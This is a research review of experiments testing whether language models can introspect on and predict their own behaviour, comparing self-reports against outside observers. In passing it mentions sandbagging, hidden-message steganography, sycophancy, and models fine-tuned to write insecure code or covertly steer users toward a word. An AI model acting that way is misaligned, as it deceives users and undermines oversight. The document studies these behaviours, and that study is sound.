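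A test of the missing step would have to separate the answer a model would give from the answer it should give. The Second Chance Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) comes close. The model sees a question it answered in an earlier session, without its old answer. The prompt says, truthfully or not, that the old answer was wrong and asks for a different one. If the model simply answered the question, it would tend to repeat its old answer, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

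Answers can also change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman measured how often each model changed its answer when the prompt said only that its response had been "lost in transmission". Some recent models changed their answers more often when the prompt said those answers were wrong, but the effect was modest, and some of these models seemed to rely on other strategies. For OpenAI's GPT models, none of the alternative explanations he tested could account for the result. This is some evidence that a model can anticipate its own answer and avoid it, which takes more than answering a rephrased question.

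### Where self-prediction breaks down

Self-prediction also failed on long answers other than film reviews. In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, most models could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their response. The researchers left these properties out of the main evaluation, so the averages above cover only kinds of prediction that seemed feasible.

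A model could predict its film review from general knowledge of itself, without simulating its answer. Someone who hates musicals, for example, can predict that they will pan one without composing the review. The models apparently either lacked such knowledge or could not use it here.

Self-prediction also gave no advantage on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama trained on its own behaviour was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour reached 76.5%. Both models evidently learned patterns in the training data about when Llama gives in. Byrne's procedure would help little here, because you can work out what you would answer by thinking about the question, but not whether you would stick to that answer under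 pressure.

Later results on such predictions are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how they would respond to altered prompts. Training improved their predictions considerably, even on prompts from a source outside the training data. But each model predicted its own responses no better than the other model did after training on the same claims.

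*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result for explanations. The researchers measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations from models of other families, even when those models were stronger. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning. The outside explainers saw only the model's inputs and outputs, so the result shows an advantage over observers with that level of access.

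Binder and colleagues found no consistent improvement on wider self-knowledge tests from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The trained models did improve on a task about predicting tokens, which resembles their training. They did not clearly improve at coordinating with a copy of themselves, deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging), or hiding messages in text (steganography).

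Blandfort and Pawar repeated the self-prediction training on four newer models and then asked about the models' general tendencies, such as how often they give in to pushback. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 38% to 43% on the single-answer questions.

| Before → after training | Accuracy on single answers | Correlation between described and measured tendencies |
|---|---|---|
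| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models improved at predicting single answers, but their descriptions of their general behaviour hardly changed. Showing the models the exact questions from the behavioural tests made little difference.

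Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model processes a prompt, it already computes much of what it needs for its answer, so training only has to connect the self-report to that computation. They suggest that how often a model gives in across many situations is instead a property of its whole policy, which no single pass through the network represents, so training can at most teach the model to associate a type of question with a memorized rate. Researchers could test this by checking whether a simple classifier can read a model's own rates from its activations.

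If the hypothesis is right, a model might accurately predict its choice in each particular case and still have no better basis than learned self-description for the general claim "I tend to choose the cautious option".

### A benchmark without fine-tuning

*Me, Myself, and π* tests whether models can predict themselves without special training. Its 796 items fall into four tasks. In word prediction, a model names a particular word of the answer it would give to an open-ended request. In prompt reconstruction, it reads one of its own responses and picks which of several paraphrased questions produced it. The third task is a clue-giving game in which a fresh copy of the model has to guess a secret word from ten clues, and the fourth is a set of ethical dilemmas.

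Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). This is an easier test than the one in Binder and colleagues' experiments, because the other models had not been trained on the target model's answers. A model that predicts its own next word by starting to compute its answer would naturally beat another model that has never seen its answers. The clue-giving game adds little evidence, because nearly every model scored above 90%, and a model may do well just because it shares word associations with its own copy.

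The ethical dilemmas are more interesting because they involve long outputs, on which self-prediction had previously failed. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. A model reasoned about each dilemma in writing ten times, and the researchers averaged the final probabilities it gave the two options. They also asked it to predict this conclusion without reasoning in writing, and separately to give an immediate judgement. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate judgements were.

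The paper presents this as definitive evidence that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour, but that seems too strong. A prompt that mentions careful step-by-step reasoning might make the model judge more carefully, which would tend to bring its answer closer to the one it reaches by reasoning. The researchers' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. When they asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. A useful control would ask for a careful judgement without mentioning the model's future answer. Another would ask a different model to predict GPT-5.2's conclusions.

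### Knowing whether one knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested a related kind of self-prediction before these experiments. Kadavath and colleagues had models predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly, without answering it first, and compared these predictions with other models' predictions. Binder and colleagues describe the results of that comparison as mixed but generally positive for models at about the level of GPT-3.

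Correctness is harder to predict by self-simulation than the second letter of an answer, because it also depends on the facts. Internally producing the answer "Togo" doesn't establish whether "Togo" is right, though the model could use its own uncertainty to estimate this. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might report 80% confidence when it assigns its answer a probability of 80%. In their early tests, however, correctness was among the properties on which most models failed to beat the guessing baseline.

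An outsider also has good information about whether a model's answer is correct. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and an outsider that knows the right answer can check the response directly. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the predictor could see the response, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen knew more of the answers. Without seeing the response, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did about as well at predicting Llama's, with 78.2%.

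These two figures are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they appear, because Llama's accuracy on MMLU is 78.3% and a predictor that always predicted "correct" would score about the same. But Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns with other models and without training. They also trained one small model on the combined records of eight models, and on average it predicted correctness 2.2 percentage points better than eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. Much of what makes a model's correctness predictable is therefore common to many models.

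This shared difficulty could hide a smaller private signal. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for one with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They ran the same questions through three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, from either its own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, the probes usually predicted about as well from another model's activations as from the model's own.

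The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On those questions, a signal that the other model will succeed also predicts the target's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which was statistically significant for all three models on all three factual datasets. There was no such advantage in maths.

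The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues consider this consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory. That is plausible, since models may differ more in which obscure facts they have stored than in which calculations are hard for them. It also helps explain the null result from Xiao and colleagues, who tested on ordinary samples of questions. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

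Ackerman tested whether models act on such information. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. It never has to state how confident it is. A model with useful access to its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. A model could also simply delegate questions that look hard, so he controlled for topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and other visible signs of difficulty.

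Many of the 17 models delegated more often on questions they had previously got wrong, but the relationship was weak, with partial correlations of at most 0.3. For some models, Ackerman could also measure how evenly they had spread their probability over the multiple-choice options when first answering. This uncertainty predicted delegation better, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Both correlations were generally stronger in more recent models. The game may understate what some models have access to, because several hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record.

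## Comparing self-reports with outside observers

Suppose a model's reports about itself are still 80% accurate after a shift. The model might have worked out the new answers from something anyone could see, such as the text of the conversation. Experiments on models therefore need the same comparison with an outside observer that Nisbett and Wilson made with people. If the observer also scores 80%, the model's accuracy is no evidence of privileged access. If the observer scores 60%, the model has a 20-point advantage that needs an explanation.

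A model may have introspective access even if an outside observer is equally accurate, just as a patient can feel feverish while a nurse reads a thermometer, and both can be right. Nor do more accurate self-reports prove access, because the observer may be in a bad position to judge. How to interpret either result depends heavily on what the observer is given. In cross-prediction, the observer had thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. Other experiments have given observers only the model's text, a nearly identical set of weights, the correct labels to learn from, or even the activations that the report describes.

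### Reading the same text

Comșa and Shanahan had a good reason for choosing sampling temperature as their example of minimal introspection. Humans have no such setting, so the model can't be imitating human reports about it. They add that the model need not show how it infers its temperature from a sentence. It could write a sample sentence in a hidden inner monologue, reflect on it there, and report only its conclusion.

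Song and colleagues reply that hiding the sentence makes no practical difference, because anyone could prompt the model for a sentence and judge the model's temperature from that. They tested this with sentences that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini Flash models had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Each model had judged its own temperature straight after writing. All four models then judged the temperature behind the sentences, seeing only the sentence and a description of what the prompt had asked for.

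The models judged themselves no more accurately than other models judged them. In the second round, they also did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences. Neither kind of judgement was more accurate than chance.

A tie at chance is less informative than a tie at 80%, but it still counts against access. The requests for "crazy" and "factual" sentences had made style a misleading clue, so a model with private information about its temperature should have easily outperformed an outside observer. There is also reason to expect little private information here, because the temperature rescales the logits after the network has computed them, and the model never receives its value. The model's only private clue would be that its text keeps including tokens to which it had given a low probability. An observer that assigns different probabilities would be worse at spotting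 this. Either the models did not use this clue, or one short sentence contained too little of it.

### A near-identical model

Different models make different predictions about language, which complicates any comparison between them. If a model answers questions about grammar purely from what it has learned about English, its answers will probably fit the behaviour of a similarly trained model better than that of a very different one. They may fit its own behaviour best of all, because no other model is as similar to it.

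Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in a study of 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail that makes one ungrammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ follows directly from the probabilities it assigns them:

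$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked each model in words, for example "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with 1 and 2 as the possible answers. The second measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences. If model A uses its own probabilities to answer, its $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should follow its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ more closely than it follows model B's, even when B is nearly identical to A. The most similar models in the study were versions of the OLMo-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights.

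The grammar analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed at least slightly, because pairs that every model gets right cannot reveal an advantage. A second experiment asked models to choose between two possible next words in 4,000 texts. Half came from Wikipedia and recent news. The rest were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words, which have no correct continuation, so models could not agree simply because they all chose the right word.

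Models did well on grammar whether measured by their answers in words or by their probabilities, so they evidently understood the questions. But the two measures correlated only weakly, never above 0.25, even within a single model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. Relative to what similarity predicted, the correlation was about 0.05 higher for unrelated models than for a model and itself. The word-prediction experiment showed the same pattern on all four kinds of text.

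The study found no sign of introspection even when the analysis included only the large models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters, so small model size doesn't explain the result. A better objection is that the study covered only open models from around 2024, because the method needs logits that most companies don't release, and that nobody had trained these models to report on themselves. The results of Binder and colleagues are consistent with the point about training, since their models predicted their own behavior about as well as guessing before they were trained to do it. Song and colleagues suspect that uncontrolled differences between the models produced part of the advantage seen after training.

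The control for similarity may be too strict, however. Suppose model A's answers were a noisy readout of its own probabilities and nothing else. If $s_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, A's answers would correlate with B's probabilities at

$$r_{AB} = r_{AA} \times s_{AB}$$

With $r_{AA} = 0.25$ and a near-twin at $s_{AB} = 0.96$, the expected correlation is 0.24. Model A has a similarity of 1 with itself, so it falls on the same line as every other model and the analysis would find no extra advantage. The missing advantage alone therefore can't rule out access. The low correlations are stronger evidence, because they show that any access these models had was too noisy to be very useful. A pure readout also doesn't explain why unrelated models did better than similarity predicted.

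### A classifier that sees only the words

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models about their activations instead of their probabilities. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live score of their own brain activity and tries to change it. The researchers ran first-person sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through a model and averaged the activations over each sentence $x$ to get a single vector $\bar{h}(x)$. They then chose a direction $w$ and labelled the sentence by how far its vector pointed that way:

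$$y(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar{h}(x) > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a cut-off. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one, without any explanation of what the labels meant.

Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples. It did best when $w$ was the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It also had some success with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, many of which have no obvious meaning. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a limited set of their own internal directions.

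The sentence itself largely determines the label, so an observer who never sees the activations could learn to predict the labels from the sentences alone if the rule is simple enough. For the moral direction, one obvious rule is to check whether the sentence describes decent behaviour, since most sentences with one of the labels do.

Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by randomly scrambling the moral labels, as described earlier. The models then did little better than always giving the more common label. The task was still possible in principle. A classifier can find a direction that fits even scrambled labels, because it has thousands of activation values and only 900 sentences to fit. This arbitrary direction assigns a label to every new sentence, and a model with access to its activations could report that label. The result was similar in a variant using a Qwen model that accepts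 longer prompts, which allowed enough sentences to determine the direction.

In this control, the model succeeds where reading the sentence would be enough and fails where it would not. Both explanations predict that result, so it does not prove that the model relied on the text in the original test. People can report hunger but not the activity of an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and Ji-An and colleagues claim only that models can monitor some directions, especially meaningful ones. If they are right, scrambling the meaning would hurt performance even if the model were introspecting.

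Singh and colleagues' simple classifiers predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the model did. These labels had seemed to be better evidence of access because they have no obvious meaning to pick up on. The classifiers saw only "layer-0" representations, the vectors for individual words before the network has combined them, averaged over each sentence, which discards word order. They learned from 100 to 400 sentences, the same number as the model.

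A classifier like this takes far less compute to run than a language model, so the model also fails the test of privileged access that Song and colleagues proposed in their temperature study. The original results from Ji-An and colleagues also count against privileged access, because the model did significantly worse than an ideal observer of its activations. If the model was using its activations, it missed much of the information in them.

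### Reporting which belief is stronger

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using conflicts between what a model has learned and what is in its prompt. They were testing one proposed indicator of consciousness and do not claim to measure consciousness itself. One example prompt contains a statement, attributed to the Encyclopedia Britannica, that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, followed by the question of who manufactured it. The model has learned that the answer is Nissan.

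The researchers measured how strongly each answer figured in the model's processing while it reasoned. They copied a hidden state from that reasoning into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x", and checked whether the model went on to mention Fiat. The "belief dominance" of an answer $b$ during a piece of reasoning $g$ is the share of hidden states that pass this check:

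$$\text{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here $|g|$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the answer appears and 0 otherwise. The researchers sorted the scores into three classes, showed each model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the class of a new example. The models often did better than chance.

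Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the layer-0 vectors of only two names from each prompt. For a prompt suggesting that Rome is the capital of France, for example, one classifier received the vectors for "France" and "Rome" and another received those for "Paris" and "Rome". Neither received the rest of the prompt, so neither could detect the false claim. The three classes were equally common, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

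| Accuracy at predicting the class | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, suggested answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier, subject and suggested answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier, learned and suggested answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The comparison shows that the names alone provide a good deal of information about the labels. It doesn't show that an observer would outperform the models with equal training, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30. Singh and colleagues suggest that the names are informative because models have stronger knowledge of frequently mentioned things and are harder to persuade otherwise. A model could also use the names to predict the labels without monitoring its beliefs.

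Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested a shift in the model's activations by injecting a vector for the suggested answer. The model then predicted higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the learned one, so its predictions depend causally on how it represents the suggested answer. But a model that estimated dominance from the names would react in the same way, because the injected vector would alter its representation of one of the names. The experiment is good evidence of grounding, but it doesn't show that the model's reports use information an outside observer lacks.

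### Keeping the text fixed

If the text reveals the answer, an experimenter can hold the text constant. Ji-An and colleagues do this in *In-Context Neurofeedback* when testing whether a model can control its activations, which is a different ability from reporting them. In one of their activation-control tasks, the model had to write a new sentence that would receive a given label. A model that has seen enough examples can succeed just by writing about something kind, without any special access to its activations.

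In the stricter version, the model is told to maximize a score but has to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, receiving only the score after each turn. In some sessions the score rises as the model's activations become more "positive", in others as they become more "negative", and in the rest it is random. An observer who reads the conversation can't tell what the score measures, but a model with access to its activations could in principle find out by trial and error.

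The activations usually became more positive over the session whatever the score rewarded, so most of the change was unrelated to control. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three sets of sentences, some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. This weakens the original claim of control. However, the task is hard because the model has to guess what is being rewarded and then find a way to change its processing while writing exactly the same words, so failing it is only weak evidence about whether models can report their activations.

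A follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), separates two kinds of control that the original experiments mixed together. A model might use access to its activations to choose better sentences, or it might change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. When another model writes the sentences, only the second kind is possible. This comparison needs a further control, because the other model could still raise the score by choosing sentences based on hints in the conversation.

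### Giving the observer the activations

The arrangement most favourable to an outside observer gives it the internal state itself and trains it on correct descriptions of other states. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model still has an advantage under these conditions. The main target model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions called features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They fed a feature's vector into an "explainer" model as if it were a word and trained the explainer to describe what activates the feature, for example "city names". The explainers were either trained copies of the target or other models, and the target's own weights stayed fixed.

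To score a description, the researchers used it to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and correlated the prediction with the real activity. They trained the explainers only on individual features, then tested them on new features and on whole activation vectors, which combine many features. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100. For one of the two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into the larger model's format.

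| Explainer | Similarity of activations to the target's | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | Same model | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with translation | 21.5% | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without translation | Not measured | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 40.6 | 21.1 |

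The distribution shift widened the target's lead over Qwen from 4.5 points on new features to 28.6 points on whole activations. On whole activations, Qwen also did worse than a method that scored about 40 by copying the description of the most similar training feature. The target also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on another measure of description quality, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

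Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but Singh and colleagues object that it follows from the architecture. A model's later layers already work with vectors in its own format, whereas another model first has to learn to translate them, so the target would have an advantage even if it had no special way of processing its own states. The results in the table support this objection. Llama 3 8B, a separate but closely related model, described the target's activations as well as the target did, and training the translation layer nearly tripled the larger model's score on whole activations.

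The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Li and colleagues themselves propose that similar activations predict good explanations, and treat this as a way to quantify privileged access. By the grammar study's standard, however, an advantage that extends to a near-identical model does not count as privileged access. Another reason not to call this introspection is that the researchers extract the vector and give it to the explainer as input, so the explainer need not be in the state it describes.

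Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the effect of removing a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question. The observer sometimes predicted a model's results better than the model itself did. Qwen predicted Llama's results exactly 33.1% of the time, while Llama predicted its own exactly 18.2% of the time. Li and colleagues still see some privileged access, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other, which can't result simply from one model being easier to explain.

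The results of a third task are harder to attribute to a shared format. The researchers took an activation from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it while the model was processing "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether this would change the model's answer, and to what. Qwen's predictions of its own results were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama's predictions of Qwen's results. Llama's predictions of its own results were exactly right 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen's predictions of Llama's.

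The researchers then trained each model to predict its own results without seeing the inserted activation. Qwen still scored 59.9% and Llama 45.2%, each better than the other model had done at predicting the same results with the activation. There was no vector to read in this test, so a shared format for reading vectors can't explain the advantage. Self-simulation might explain it, because a model asked to predict its own completion of "Paris is the capital of" can compute that completion directly.

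## Changing behaviour by fine-tuning and checking the self-report

The comparisons with outside observers mostly kept a model's dispositions fixed and varied who predicted them. Fine-tuning changes the dispositions themselves by changing the model's weights. Researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a new behaviour, such as taking gambles, and check that it behaves differently. They then ask it about the behaviour in a new conversation that contains none of its earlier choices, since it could otherwise infer its tendencies from them.

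If fine-tuning makes a model reckless and the model then describes itself as reckless, the new disposition may have changed the self-report, or the training examples may have changed the disposition and the self-report separately.

### Learning another model's answers

Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no further training in self-prediction. On prompts where the model's old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

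The model's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. This favours introspective access, since a stored description would still have fit the old behaviour better. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions were wrong about the new behaviour, and at least 43% matched neither. Anyone who relied on them to learn how fine-tuning had changed the model would usually have been misled.

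A rough calculation shows how far the predictions moved. Suppose that a share $t$ of them follow the new behaviour and the rest follow the old. Each prediction is right about the behaviour it follows with probability $a$, and matches the other behaviour by luck with probability $c$. Then

$$\text{match with new} = ta + (1-t)c, \qquad \text{match with old} = (1-t)a + tc$$

If $a$ is 49.4%, GPT-4o's average accuracy before the change, the two results imply that $c$ is about 8% and $t$ is about 66%. On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the predictions had changed along with the behaviour.

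The other third need not come from a stored description. A little fine-tuning most easily changes answers that were close calls. If a model gave "cat" a probability of 35% and "bear" 33%, a slight shift would put "bear" first and leave "cat" almost as likely. A noisy reading of the model's new state would then often produce the old answer. Close calls are also hard to predict even before fine-tuning, so 49.4% is probably too high a standard for these prompts.

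Binder and colleagues also tried other models and checked for mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model gives the same few answers to everything and so becomes easier to predict. When they trained on more of Claude's answers, the model began to lose its ability to predict itself. This limits the method, because a large change in behaviour can damage the reporting ability researchers want to test.

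Self-simulation would explain the main result well. It uses the model's current weights, so the predictions change as soon as the weights do. The reports are then grounded, but only in the model's answer to one particular prompt, and asking about a general tendency is a harder test.

### Naming a trained tendency

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on behaviour that followed an unstated policy and then asked them about it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts an example in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." The training examples contained the code but did not describe it as insecure.

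In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller guaranteed rewards. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned to play "Make Me Say", a game in which it steers someone into saying a target word ("ring" or "spring") without using the word or revealing the aim.

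The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "What word do you want the user to say?" They compared ordinary adapters with very small ones, and with a single fixed vector added to the model's activations. The table gives the share of responses that showed awareness of the trained behaviour.

| Source of the new behaviour | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
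|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on all layers, rank 32 | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Adapter on one layer, rank 1 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from an adapter's effects | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The perfect scores on gambles are the least convincing result. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which is itself a choice between a risky and a safe option. A model that has learned to pick the risky option might answer "risk" without describing itself. The word game is harder to explain this way because it rewards the model for avoiding the target word, yet the model could often identify the word when asked.

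The reports were also specific to the trained behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the vector for gambling and asked about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of responses showed awareness of the behaviour they asked about. A general tendency to admit faults would have produced a higher rate.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found that a vector was enough in the gambling experiment. They argue that fine-tuning of this kind works largely by adding the same vector to the activations whatever the prompt. This suggests a simple explanation for the reports, in which a vector that stands for something like "risk" could make the model choose gambles and also make it say "risk" when asked to describe itself.

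Whether that would be introspective access depends on what the disposition is. If the disposition is the vector, the report depends on the disposition, as grounding requires. But if the disposition is the way the model weighs options, the vector could produce the right words without the report depending on that weighing. In either case, the model need not represent the tendency as its own, just as a model that says "love" under stimulation need not represent itself as thinking about love.

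Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for gambling and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and suggested that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different tasks. This suggestion seems to go beyond the evidence. Each vector encodes the behaviour that fine-tuning added, so two unrelated behaviours should give unrelated vectors even if the model uses one general mechanism to report both.

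### Random preferences

A report that a model likes risk contains little information, and a model could get it right from a crude association. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore asked for numbers. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character chose whichever option $o$ had the higher total

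$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense about condos was no help in guessing the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all. Each example included an instruction to imagine being a character, such as Macbeth, and the option that character would choose, but never the weights. The researchers then gave each model 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was using. These correlated with the random target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked.

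In separate conversations, the models considered further choices but reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten such reports per character. To check that the models weren't just drawing on common sense they had before fine-tuning, they asked the original models the same questions and compared those answers with the fine-tuned models' attribute weights.

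A second round of fine-tuning taught the models to report weights, using correct reports for 50 of the characters. The researchers tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. Finally, they tested whether this training helped the models report preferences they already had, using 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose choices had not appeared in any fine-tuning examples.

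| Correlation between reported weights and the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training on other characters' reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

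A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues point out that 0.74 is close to the highest correlation people have achieved in similar studies, about 0.80.

The gain on existing preferences is large but less well controlled, because those preferences were not drawn at random. GPT-4o's assumptions about what Jean Valjean wants from a cereal presumably come from common sense, which could produce both the choice and the report. Training on reports may have taught the models to express such assumptions better, for example by giving an unwanted attribute a negative number. To test this, researchers could train a different model on the same reports and ask it for GPT-4o's weights. If it did equally well, the gain would not be evidence of introspective access.

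A model can learn to act on random preferences without becoming able to report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models and found that models of all sizes learned the choices well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report the weights with any accuracy.

*Me, Myself, and π* uses more randomness in its random-label test, in which Qwen3-8B learned to respond to questions with arbitrary words. When asked to predict its first or second word, the model could choose only from the 50 words used in the test. Guessing would be right 2% of the time, and no theory of how AI assistants behave could improve on that, but the model's predictions improved after fine-tuning.

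However, random labels can only test memory. No rule connects the word for one question to the word for another, so the model has no disposition to report on a question it has not seen. The researchers themselves explain the result as a learned association. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this problem by randomizing the weights instead of the individual answers. Macbeth's weights determine his choice between any two condos, including condos that never appeared in training.

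### Inferred from the examples or read from the state

A model can't guess random weights from common sense, and it can't consult its own choices when it reports the weights in a separate conversation. But these precautions don't show that the report depends on the preference it describes. A statistician could use Macbeth's 50 choices to estimate what he wants from a condo, and fine-tuning might have led the model to a similar conclusion. This would be out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers something that its training examples jointly imply.

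The same training might then give the model both an ability to choose as Macbeth would and, separately, a stored fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". This is especially plausible because the characters have names. The model could have stored Macbeth's taste in ceilings in much the same way as the fact that he murdered Duncan, and could report it without examining how it makes Macbeth's decisions.

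Betley and colleagues noted the same ambiguity in their own results. They could not tell whether the models used a kind of introspection when questioned, or whether the behaviour and the report were "two different effects of the same training data". Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. It occurs when an intervention changes an internal state and also causes an accurate report of that state, but the report does not depend on the state.

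Plunkett and colleagues concede that their fine-tuning may have had this side effect. Singh and colleagues consider Plunkett's result the most carefully controlled positive one in the field, but agree that the models may be retrieving stored facts about their preferences. They also note that the weights are private only from an observer who sees a single conversation, since anyone who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate them, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

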